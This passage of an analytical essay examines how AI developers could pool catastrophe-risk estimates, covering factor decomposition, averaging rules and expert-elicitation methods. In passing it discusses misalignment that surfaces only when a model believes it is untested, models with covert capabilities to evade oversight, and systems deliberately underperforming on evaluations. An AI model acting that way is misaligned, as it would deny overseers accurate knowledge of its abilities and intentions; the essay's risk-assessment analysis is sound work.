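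Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has a similar structure, but with verbal ratings in place of numbers. It covers misalignment that arises without anyone engineering it and that could cause catastrophic harm through one of eight listed pathways. Anthropic divides this "covered risk" into three types. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each type,

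risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated.

The company's ratings were as follows.

| Type of misalignment | Occurrence | Expected harm | Would Anthropic mitigate the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low, with less confidence | Likely |

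Mowshowitz described both the split and the three-part product as accounting identities, which are true by definition but help only if someone can measure the terms. He also doubted that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, since it might appear only when the model is confident that nobody is testing it.

When Anthropic deployed Claude Fable 5.1, it again attributed the move from "very low" to "low" to greater uncertainty. This move adjusted the total rather than any one factor, so an organiser who collected only Anthropic's factors and multiplied them would miss the adjustment.

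Multiplying Anthropic's terms gives an expected amount of harm, but developers deciding on an irreversible step need the probability of one agreed event. They could keep the same structure and replace two terms. The expected harm would become the chance that the misalignment causes the catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and the unmitigated fraction would become the chance that safeguards fail to prevent it.

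### Why the order of averaging matters

Two more hypothetical developers, F and G, each divide a risk into the chance of a dangerous flaw and the chance that the flaw causes a catastrophe.

| | F's factors and total | G's factors and total | Average of the totals | Product of the averaged factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is higher on one factor | 10% × 1% = 0.1% | 1% × 10% = 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
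| F is higher on both | 10% × 10% = 1% | 1% × 1% = 0.01% | 0.505% | 0.30% |

In both rows each factor averages 5.5%, and multiplying the two averages gives a total of 0.30%. When each developer is higher on one factor, this is three times the total they both estimate, because the organiser has in effect multiplied F's high chance of a flaw by G's high chance that a flaw is disastrous. When F is higher on both, averaging the factors first gives too little weight to F's view that the two dangers occur together.

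If *x* is a developer's first factor and *y* its second, then

average of *xy* = (average of *x*) × (average of *y*) + covariance of *x* and *y*.

The covariance is positive when developers who are high on one factor tend to be high on the other, and negative when they tend to be low on the other. Here F and G are each 4.5 percentage points from the average on each factor, so the covariance is −0.2025 percentage points in the first row of the table and +0.2025 in the second. Adding these to 0.3025% gives 0.1% and 0.505%.

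When the factors are larger, the two methods can give results on opposite sides of the 1.5% action threshold. If F says 20% and 20% while G says 2% and 2%, their totals average 2.02%, so the group should refrain, but the averaged factors give 1.21%, so the group would proceed. The reverse can also happen. If F says 30% and 3% while G says 3% and 30%, both put the risk at 0.9%, but the averaged factors give 2.7%, so the group would refrain from a step that both developers consider acceptable.

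The gap can widen as the chain gets longer. If F gives 10% for every factor and G gives 1%, the average of their totals is 1.7 times the product of the averaged factors in a chain of two factors, 3 times in a chain of three, and 18 times in a chain of six, the length of Carlsmith's.

Real developers probably resemble the case where F is higher on both factors more often than they resemble the other case. A company that distrusts its own tests has reason to give higher estimates for both the chance of a hidden flaw and the chance that its safeguards miss the resulting harm. If so, averaging the factors first will usually give a lower risk estimate than averaging the totals.

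The arithmetic mean has this effect because it does not preserve independence. Suppose F and G each think the two events are independent, so that learning about one wouldn't change their estimate of the other. An organiser who gives both developers equal credence can't treat the events as independent. When F's estimates are higher for both, discovering a flaw is evidence that F understands the situation better, since F thought a flaw ten times as likely as G did. The organiser's credence in F rises from 50% to 91%, and the pooled chance that the flaw causes a catastrophe rises from 5.5% to 9.2%. Multiplying 5.5% by 9.2% gives 0.505%, the average of the totals. An organiser can therefore average the factors without error by weighting each developer's estimate of a factor by the product of that developer's estimates of the earlier factors.

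Geometric means nearly avoid the problem. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and multiplication gives the same result in any order. In both rows of the table, the geometric mean of each factor is 3.16%, so the product is 0.1%, which is also the geometric mean of the totals. The geometric mean of odds, which averages log odds, gives almost the same result because when a probability is small, its odds are nearly equal to it. This method gives 0.105% from the factors and 0.100% from the totals.

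The near-agreement disappears when factors are large, as several of Carlsmith's are. Suppose F says 90% and 10% while G says 10% and 90%. Both totals are 9%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 50% for each factor and so 25% for the product. Taking geometric means of the probabilities themselves would give 9% either way, but it would also give each factor's event a 30% chance of happening and a 30% chance of not happening, when the two must sum to 100%. Even when the two orders agree, the figure may not be correct. If F's total is 1% and G's is 0.01%, a pooled risk of 0.1% is only a tenth of F's estimate.

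### What the parts reveal

Collecting the factors can reveal a disagreement that the totals hide. F and G both estimate the risk at 0.1%, but they differ tenfold on each factor, in opposite directions. An organiser who saw only the totals would think they agreed. If F is right about the flaw and G about its consequences, the risk is 1%, ten times what either estimated. If each is right about the other factor, it is 0.01%. Their matching totals are therefore weak evidence that the risk is close to 0.1%.

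In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI produced the fullest published attempt to build AI risk estimates from parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success to give an expected annual loss, with and without AI assistance. The chance of success is calculated from a chain of steps, each conditional on the earlier ones.

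These models mostly pool totals, even though experts estimate the individual factors. Each expert gives a range for every factor. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the total and repeats this many times. Each simulated total therefore reflects one expert's beliefs. The methodology also used a language model to play five cybersecurity experts and took the arithmetic mean of their answers to each question. This averages each factor before the total is calculated, which loses any tendency for the same simulated expert to give high estimates throughout.

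Nine human specialists gave estimates for one of the models after two rounds of questioning separated by a discussion. Murray and colleagues found that the specialists differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Some of that difference is automatic, because only probabilities are capped at 1. But it still shows where more evidence would help most, which a single figure for annual damage could not. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and published them partly so that other experts could challenge them.

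Parts are also easier to check than a total. In a small test of the method, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer is weak evidence, but someone shown only a final risk of 0.3% would have had much less information to check.

Different developers may also have good evidence about different factors. One may have tested thoroughly for hidden flaws, while another has years of records of how people try to misuse its models. An organiser who has their estimates of each factor can give each company more weight where its evidence is better, provided they are all estimating the same chain of events. A record of attempts by amateurs, for instance, doesn't measure how often skilled groups would succeed.

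For an irreversible step, the main advantage of having the parts of an estimate may be that developers can change one and keep the others. Suppose a model behind its developer's safeguards has a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw, the flaw has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and the safeguards fail 5% of the time. The risk is 0.01%. If the developer publishes the weights and outsiders run the model without safeguards, the 5% becomes 100% and the risk rises to 0.2%. The other two parts may also need to rise, because outsiders can retrain the model, but the developers at least know which numbers to reconsider.

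### How chains go wrong

A chain includes only the routes to catastrophe that somebody has written down. Risk analysts can add a "leak term", the probability that the event happens in some way the model omits. Murray and colleagues acknowledged its importance but set it to zero to keep their first models simple. Suppose developers list eight pathways and put each at 0.1%. The total is 0.8%, well below the 1.5% threshold. If the pathways they missed add another 0.8%, the real figure is 1.6%. Pooling cannot reveal the error when every developer works from the same list, because the omission is then a shared bias.

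Anthropic's argument depends on its eight pathways covering the important cases, and Mowshowitz rejected that claim. He accepted the list as a reasonable set of things that might go wrong, but argued that preparing specifically for those eight makes them unrepresentative of the rest. If he is right, a low risk on the listed pathways is poor evidence of a low risk on the unlisted ones.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts cannot assign a probability to a particular event in the last group, so an estimate based on history or a fixed list leaves that group out. The paper proposes that one team keep writing detailed scenarios while separate insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs. A US terrorism insurance programme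 already does something similar, and has required insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta. Writing scenarios would move some dangers out of the unimagined group, but it can't show how many remain. Underwriting may also lower some estimates, because a frightening story can look much less likely once somebody has to specify every step.

A direct estimate of the total can allow for unlisted routes. An expert who thinks about whether a capable state could break into a network will draw on cases where attackers succeeded by methods the expert couldn't name. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason not to divide a question too finely. They also warn that experts who answer narrow questions may each imagine a different mechanism, so their combined answers describe a scenario that makes no sense. But an expert who estimates the total directly can forget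 unusual routes too.

Long chains can also produce totals that are too low because people hesitate to give high probabilities. If each of six steps really has a 90% chance given the ones before, the total is 53%, but someone who cautiously says 70% each time gets 12%. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. That one result cannot prove 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than the forecaster first thought, and the sixth probability should reflect that. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this pattern the "multiple-stage fallacy". It can also exaggerate risk, if a developer splits the path to safety into six steps and gives each too low a probability.

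The most serious danger in Anthropic's structure is probably that estimators may fail to condition later factors on earlier ones. Many of Anthropic's ratings rely on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. If that claim is wrong, misalignment is more likely to have gone unnoticed and safeguards are more likely to miss the harm. Anthropic recognised that many of its other claims would then fail too.

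Suppose a developer is 90% confident that its model has no such abilities. If it is right, there is a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw and a 5% chance that safeguards would miss it. If it is wrong, the chances are 20% and 80%. Assume for simplicity that a missed flaw always leads to catastrophe. Averaged over both cases, the chance of a flaw is 2.9% and the chance that safeguards would miss one is 12.5%. If the developer multiplies these averages, it gets a 0.36% risk of catastrophe. The correct figure is 90% of 0.05% plus 10% of 16%, or 1.6%. The second factor should have been 57%, the chance that safeguards miss a flaw given that there is one. An organiser who averages the factors when F is higher on both makes the same mistake, but across developers instead of within one.

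Mowshowitz similarly objected to Anthropic's claim that it would be somewhat likely to mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argued that if such misalignment exists, the company has already failed to detect it, which makes successful mitigation less likely. The inputs to SaferAI's risk models also depend on each other. Murray and colleagues note that more people may attempt an attack when it is more likely to succeed, but their models don't include that link. The models also leave out the possibility that tests understate an AI system's abilities, either because the testers tried too little or because the system deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect that this common cause would outweigh every other input if they included it.

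### Collecting both

Developers can get most of the benefit of estimating the parts without relying on them for the final figure. Once they have agreed on the event and the chain of steps leading to it, each developer should write down its total before estimating any factor, since otherwise it will probably just multiply the factors to get the total. It should then estimate each factor conditional on the earlier ones, and separately estimate the probability that the event happens by any route outside the chain.

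The organiser first compares each developer's direct total with the total its parts imply. Developer C, for example, put the risk at 1%. Suppose its factors are 20%, 10% and 10%, which multiply to only 0.2%, and it left the line for other routes blank. When the organiser asks about the gap, C says that other routes probably add 0.3 percentage points. It also realises that it used its safeguards' general failure rate as the last factor, although they would fail 25% of the time against a flaw that had already passed testing. Correcting that factor raises the product to 0.5%, and adding the other routes brings the total to 0.8%. C can lower its direct total to 0.8%, or keep 1% and state that it cannot account for the remaining 0.2 points.

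The organiser then pools the revised totals and, separately, the revised factors. With the arithmetic mean, if pooling the factors gives the lower figure, the same developers are probably pessimistic across the factors, and the organiser should look for a premise behind their pessimism, such as a belief that models can hide their abilities. Each developer can then estimate the risk with and without that premise. If pooling the factors gives the higher figure, the developers disagree about how the catastrophe would happen, and new evidence about a single factor could change their totals a lot.

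The developers should compare the pooled total with the action threshold, because each total in the pool is a risk estimate that some developer believes. A product of averaged factors may match nobody's view. If the two figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold and nobody can explain why, the developers should usually wait before taking an irreversible step, since the explanation could change the decision.

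## Discussion among assessors or a formula

Developer C improved its estimate when the organiser pointed out a gap between the estimate's parts and its total. C might improve it again if it heard what Developer D knows, for example that D's testers had found a way round the kind of safeguard C relies on. But C would probably also learn that D puts the risk at 2%, and might move towards that figure simply because D sounded sure. An organiser has to decide how much contact to allow.

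There are two basic ways to combine experts' views, which *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) calls behavioural and mathematical aggregation. In behavioural aggregation, the experts talk until they settle on a joint judgement. In mathematical aggregation, an organiser questions them separately and applies a pooling rule to their answers. Structured protocols such as Delphi and IDEA use some of both.

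### Talking until everyone agrees

In a free discussion, people from the five developers meet, somebody proposes a figure, and others argue about it. The meeting ends when nobody opposes the current figure, which is the only output.

The main reason for assessors to talk is that they know different things. Suppose all five developers start with a risk estimate of 1%, and each has privately seen one warning sign that is twice as likely to appear if the step would cause a catastrophe as if it wouldn't. Each developer doubles its odds from 1:99 to 2:99 and reports a risk of about 2%, so any average of the reports is also about 2%. But if the five signs arose independently, somebody who knew about all of them would double the odds five times, to 32:99, and put the risk at about 24%. If all five signs come from the same incident, 2% is right. The reports are identical in both cases, so only someone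 who has seen the evidence can tell which case it is.

Discussion can also move estimates when nobody shares new evidence. People anchor on the first figure they hear, adjusting too little away from it, and they defer to senior or persistent colleagues. Suppose A's representative speaks first and talks the most, and the other four developers each move halfway towards A's estimate in log odds. The plain average of the five estimates falls from 2.72% to 0.43%. The group would now approve the step because the average is below its 1.5% threshold, even though it has learned only that A is confident.

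Free discussion has nevertheless done well in some experiments. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), more than 5,000 people answered general-knowledge questions, then debated some of them in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's original answers. The researchers also applied seven formulas to the original answers, including the median and an average weighted by confidence, and concluded that the formulas alone did not substantially improve accuracy.

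In that experiment, groups debated separately and the researchers then averaged their answers, so it used both discussion and a formula. Because five developers in one room are a single group, they would match the experiment more closely if each company debated internally and the organiser then pooled the five results.

*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) reanalysed four experiments in which people estimated quantities, such as the number of gumballs in a jar, before and after exchanging views, and added a replication. Communication sometimes made the average more accurate and sometimes less, depending on who gained influence and how the first estimates were distributed around the true value. An organiser who doesn't know the true value therefore can't predict whether discussion will improve the average.

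### Calculating from private estimates

At the other extreme, each developer submits a sealed estimate and the organiser combines them using a rule that everyone accepted beforehand. Nobody can anchor on a rival's figure, and the rule alone determines how much each estimate counts. The errors stay as independent as the companies' evidence and methods allow, but they will not be fully independent, because the companies read the same papers and run similar tests. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that common formulas assume full independence.

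A formula cannot bring out private evidence, as the example of the five warning signs showed. It also preserves mistakes that a brief discussion would correct. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked people to predict conditions on the Great Barrier Reef in 2016. One participant estimated that a survey would find 60 crown-of-thorns starfish in each two-minute tow, then corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion. The survey found 0.14. In a group of ten, the uncorrected mistake would have raised the average estimate by about six starfish per tow.

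### Delphi and IDEA

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from each other without meeting. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The facilitator sends every panellist the same question and briefing material.
2. Each panellist privately gives an estimate and writes down the reasons for it.
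3. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, including the reasoning behind unusual answers.
4. The panellists revise their estimates privately, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle.

A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a newer version of Delphi that lets panellists question one another directly and usually has two rounds of estimates. Each panellist first investigates the question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within that range. A facilitator then leads a discussion of the anonymous answers. Each panellist privately estimates again, and the organiser aggregates the second answers with a formula.

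The facilitator does not ask the group to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept scores anonymous and did not seek consensus, so that peer pressure would not distort individual judgements. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for researchers running rare-disease trials, recommends anonymous charts to reduce the influence of seniority and reputation.

| | Free discussion | Delphi | IDEA | Formula alone |
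|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The first figure spoken pulls the others | People cling to their own first answers, and the summary may pull them | Much as in Delphi | Nobody sees a rival's figure |
| Dominance by one party | Status and persistence count | Anonymity removes most of it | A forceful speaker can sway people, but they re-estimate in private | None, unless the formula gives one party more weight |
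| Exchange of evidence | Whatever people choose to say | Written reasons | Written reasons and direct questions | None |
| Independence of errors | Lost, with no record of earlier views | Reduced, but the first round is on record | Reduced, but the first round is on record | Limited only by shared sources and methods |

### Whether second estimates are better

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the clearer tests of IDEA. Twenty-five people in five groups estimated whether 25 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences had held up when other researchers repeated the work. They spent about 15 minutes on each finding alone and another 15 discussing it. Of their 625 estimates, 254 improved after discussion, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. On average, the estimates that improved moved 13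 percentage points towards the correct answer, and those that got worse moved 11 points away from it.

Hemming and colleagues found a smaller benefit on the reef, particularly for groups. They assigned 76 people to eight groups, which discussed the questions by email for ten days. When participants revised their best guesses, they typically became more accurate in 67% of cases, but when a group's average changed, it typically improved in only 52%. One reason is that usually only one or two members of a group changed their answer to a given question. The group result matters more for pooling because the developers will act on the average. The study had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so part of the individual improvement may have come from participants reconsidering their answers.

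Neither experiment tested judgements about very small risks. Wintle and colleagues scored forecasts by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). When a catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. Twenty-five questions are too few to distinguish forecasters whose scores differ by so little, although the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters greatly to somebody deciding whether to release a model.

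When nobody can check the answers, agreement is easy to mistake for accuracy. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts used IDEA to judge how well African plants and animals survive under different land uses. After discussion, the uncertainty around the average score shrank for 85% of the scores for land vertebrates and 88% of those for plants. Some of this narrowing is desirable, because discussion clears up ambiguous questions, but experts copying each other would have the same effect. If Developers A to E each moved halfway towards the group's average in log odds, the spread would halve while the average stayed at −4.58, so the developers would look much surer of an estimate that was no better than before.

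### Two camps that stayed apart

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the design of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About half of the 170 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and the rest were experts in the relevant subjects. They worked through 59 questions, first alone, then in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed groups. They gave individual forecasts along the way and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

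AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI after months of argument. The tournament's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), gives their final median probabilities of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 3% and 0.38%, respectively. The participants made these forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, so the levels are mainly of historical interest. The eightfold gap is more informative, because it remained even though participants were paid to persuade each other.

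One possible explanation is that the less worried camp didn't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But the institute's follow-up study, *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), suggests that unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the disagreement. It brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither side changed its estimate much after hearing the other's case.

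The participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. They expected one of the best to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20. The two groups were much closer on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do severe harm. It also depended on general views of how the world changes, which a few weeks of evidence could hardly settle.

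If the organiser had insisted on consensus, they would have had to wait indefinitely or accept a figure many participants did not believe. Participants instead gave their final forecasts privately, which kept the disagreement visible.

### Two expert panels on AI risk

Murray and colleagues approached 43 people to estimate cyberattack risks. Nine specialists took part, following the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the discussion. Covering one type of attack could require 50 best guesses from each expert, each with a range and reasons. To save time, the researchers left out steps that were already at least 85% likely to succeed without AI.

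Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly allowed for the possibility that their colleagues were right. This pattern would be harder to interpret among competing developers. If Developer E says 10% and gives a narrow range, it may be overconfident, or it may have seen a test result that it can't share.

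A much larger panel can still share a bias. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025, 214 of whom completed every round. Between rounds, the panellists saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymous comments. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody added new safeguards, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. With practical safeguards, the average fell to 12%.

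The interval doesn't account for a bias that the whole panel shares, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for AI risk surveys may be unusually concerned. They report that forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much deadlier events. Their own definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths.

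The panellists still disagreed about the most serious outcomes after three rounds. They differed most over the probability of catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues write that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers at the start of a new round, which saved time but probably encouraged people to keep their first figures.

### Language models as panel members

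Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. In a study first published in February 2026, Lorenz and Fritz gave one model five professional roles, such as malware engineer and intelligence analyst, and ran a Delphi process among them. They did this separately with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced both.

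The researchers first tested the panels' accuracy by asking for single-round predictions of how often various AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, where the answers were known. The average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. On a question about the risk of malware, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by 5 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement was worse for open-ended quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues had found the same with their simulated experts, whose estimates of such quantities were up to 70% below those of the human specialists.

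The revisions showed that feedback can reduce disagreement without adding evidence. Two roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round and only 0.5 points after feedback. The same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Feedback circulated only within each model's panel, so each panel became more uniform while the gap between the models barely narrowed. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that first-round spread and disagreement between models are better guides to uncertainty than final-round spread.

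Models can also misread a question in the same way. When the researchers asked how large a ransom victims would pay, four of the five roles in each panel started from the wrong quantity because the briefing was ambiguous. The researchers found the mistake in the written reasoning, clarified the question and ran it again, which brought GPT-5.1's answers to within 6% of the human median.

Other work suggests that models benefit from real discussion. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three models estimated quantities in 14 pictures, discussed them, and then gave new private estimates, which were more accurate than the first. The models' ratings of academic papers also matched human experts' verdicts better after discussion.

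The five developers may benefit most from using such panels as a rehearsal. An organiser could put the question to several models in an afternoon, find the ambiguous wording, and fix it before any company commits to an estimate. Counting the models as extra panellists would be harder to defend, because five roles played by one model are close to a single opinion, and the leading models come from the companies whose steps the panel would be judging.

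### An order for rival developers

The evidence favours the order that IDEA uses: a private estimate, an exchange of evidence, a second private estimate, and then a formula to combine the second estimates. The first estimate records what each developer thought before it heard from the others. The exchange brings out private evidence and misunderstandings. The second estimate lets each developer respond without conceding anything in public, and the formula removes the need for agreement. Nuclear regulators similarly have experts debate the evidence on earthquake hazard without requiring them to agree.

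Competing companies would probably gain less from discussion than the participants in these experiments did. People judging starfish numbers or psychology papers had little reason to hide what they knew. If a developer withholds its most informative test results, its rivals will still hear its estimate and its confident tone, so they lose much of the benefit of discussion while most of the harm remains. The AI panels don't settle how large this effect would be, since the cyber specialists were not rival companies and only nine members of the 272-person panel worked at frontier AI companies. None of the procedures stops a developer from reporting a lower risk than it believes.

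The organiser could ask an outside assessor with access to every company's evidence, such as METR, to write a summary that includes the findings but leaves out the methods. The assessor could say, for example, that two companies' warning signs came from the same incident, without naming the companies or explaining how they found it. The summary should probably leave out the estimates too, because anonymity offers little protection among five companies that know each other's public positions, and a figure without its evidence would mostly just pull the other estimates towards it. The developers would then not see when their own answers were far from the others, so the assessor would have to ask them privately about possible mistakes.

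Each developer should give a reason for any change in its second estimate, and the organiser should calculate the pooled figure for both rounds. If the average falls from 2.72% to 0.43% because the assessor has shown that a frightening test result was a software error, the developers can rely on the lower figure. If nobody can name new evidence, they should keep using the first-round figure.

The organiser should also keep the first-round estimate of a developer that later withdraws, because the withdrawal may be strategic. Hemming and colleagues recommend discarding the answers of people who leave after the first round, and found that this made their groups slightly more accurate. But most of the 18 people who left their study did so because they were too busy.

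The process need not take long. The reef study took five weeks by email, and Hemming and colleagues thought a two-day workshop could replace most of that. If A still says 0.1% and E still says 10% after both have seen the same summary, the persuasion tournament suggests that several more months of argument might not lead them to agree. The organiser should then apply the formula to their current estimates.

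## Arithmetic mean, geometric mean of odds, and median

After the developers give their second estimates, the organiser has to combine the five numbers into one. The simplest pooling rules are the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of odds and the median. Developers A to E put the risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%, which gives an arithmetic mean of 2.72%, a geometric mean of odds equivalent to a 1.02% risk, and a median of 1%. With an action threshold of 1.5%, the group should stop if it uses the arithmetic mean and go ahead if it uses either of the others.

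### The formulas

The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is the sum of the *n* estimates divided by their number:

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* = (0.1% + 0.5% + 1% + 2% + 10%)/5 = 2.72%.

For the geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool, the organiser converts each estimate to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the *n*th root:

*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The geometric mean of the five developers' odds, *o*, is the fifth root of their product, which is about 1/97. The pooled probability is *o*/(1 + *o*), or 1.02%. Averaging the log odds and converting back gives the same answer.

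The median is the middle estimate when the organiser lists them in order, which here is Developer C's 1%.

If every estimate is below 50%, the geometric mean of odds is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and the gap grows as the developers disagree more. Suppose again that the true risk is 3%. A's estimate, which decides the outcome without pooling, is too low by 3.43 in log odds, the median by 1.12, the geometric mean of odds by 1.10 and the arithmetic mean by 0.10. The arithmetic mean is this accurate partly by luck. If the true risk were 0.3%, the arithmetic mean would be nine times too high, and the group would give up a step worth taking.

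### How far one developer can move the result

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to E as given | 2.72%, stop | 1.02%, go | 1%, go |
| A says 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | 2.70%, stop | 0.26%, go | 1%, go |
| E says 50% instead of 10% | 10.7%, stop | 1.6%, stop | 1%, go |
| A says 0.0001%, the other four say 10% | 8.0%, stop | 1.1%, go | 10%, stop |
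| Three say 1%, two say 90% | 36.6%, stop | 13.3%, stop | 1%, go |

The arithmetic mean is sensitive to high estimates and almost indifferent to how low the low ones are. Since no probability is negative, the sum of the estimates is at least as large as the highest of them, so

arithmetic mean ≥ highest estimate/*n*.

With five developers and a threshold of 1.5%, the rule gives a veto to any developer who puts the risk above 7.5%. Given the estimates from A to D, E could have stopped the step with any estimate above 3.9%. A larger group raises the estimate needed for a veto, to above 30% with twenty developers.

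The geometric mean of odds has no such floor. If one developer divides its odds by a thousand, the pooled odds fall by a factor of about four (the fifth root of a thousand), and that developer can keep lowering them without limit. In the fourth row of the table, four developers put the risk at 10%, yet the group goes ahead because the fifth said one in a million. If the fifth had said zero, the pooled risk would be zero. An organiser who uses this rule should set a lowest permitted estimate. With a minimum of 0.01%, the pooled risk in that row would be 2.7%, and the group would stop.

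The median ignores extreme estimates in both directions. With an odd number of developers, the median is below the threshold exactly when most of the estimates are, so it leads to the same decisions as a majority vote. It therefore shares the fault that makes voting seem crude, which is that two developers out of five can be 90% sure of a catastrophe without changing the decision.

The median, however, is hard to manipulate. A's estimate is already below it and E's is above it, so A cannot lower it by reporting a smaller number and E cannot raise it by reporting a larger one. With the arithmetic mean, A could lower the result by only 0.02 percentage points by reporting zero, while E could raise it by 18 points by reporting 100%. Companies that profit from releasing a model have a reason to understate the risk, but they gain little from doing so under the arithmetic mean. A company that wants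 to delay a competitor's release has a reason to overstate the risk, and doing so can raise the mean substantially.

### Why average the probabilities

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, gives a simple case where the arithmetic mean is exactly right. Several experts give different probabilities. One has taken all the available evidence into account, the others add nothing useful, and you have no idea which expert is the informed one. If each of the five developers has a one in five chance of being that expert, the risk is a fifth of 0.1%, plus a fifth of 0.5%, and so on, which comes to 2.72%.

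Expected loss gives the same answer. The five estimates give expected values from +0.93 for A to −5.70 for E, with an average of −0.82. Because expected value is linear in probability, this average equals the expected value at the arithmetic mean risk of 2.72%. At 1.02%, the geometric mean of odds, the expected value is +0.32. An organiser who gives every developer equal credence but uses the geometric mean of odds would therefore approve a step that has a negative expected value under equal credence.

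The organiser does have to average the quantity that the decision depends on. Suppose A and E had given 0.1% and 10% as risks *per year*, and the decision depends on the risk over five years. Averaging the yearly figures gives 5.05%, or 22.8% over five years. Converting each figure to a five-year risk first gives 0.5% and 41%, which average 20.7%. The lower result is right if either developer could be correct, because each year without a catastrophe is some evidence for A and should lower the estimated yearly risk.

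A common complaint about the arithmetic mean is that it loses the information in very low estimates. Somebody who says one in a million presumably has a good reason, yet the mean would be almost the same if they had said one in a thousand. The post answers that an extreme probability need not reflect strong evidence. Suppose two experts predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert's figure is more moderate, but that expert must know something remarkable about the coin to give it.

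Catastrophe estimates may be similar. If most people would put the risk of a step at about 0.1% before looking into it, A's estimate could reflect no evidence at all. E would need evidence that multiplied the odds by 111 to get from there to 10%. E could be mistaken, or could have started from a much higher figure. But the fact that A's estimate is lower is no reason to think it is better informed.

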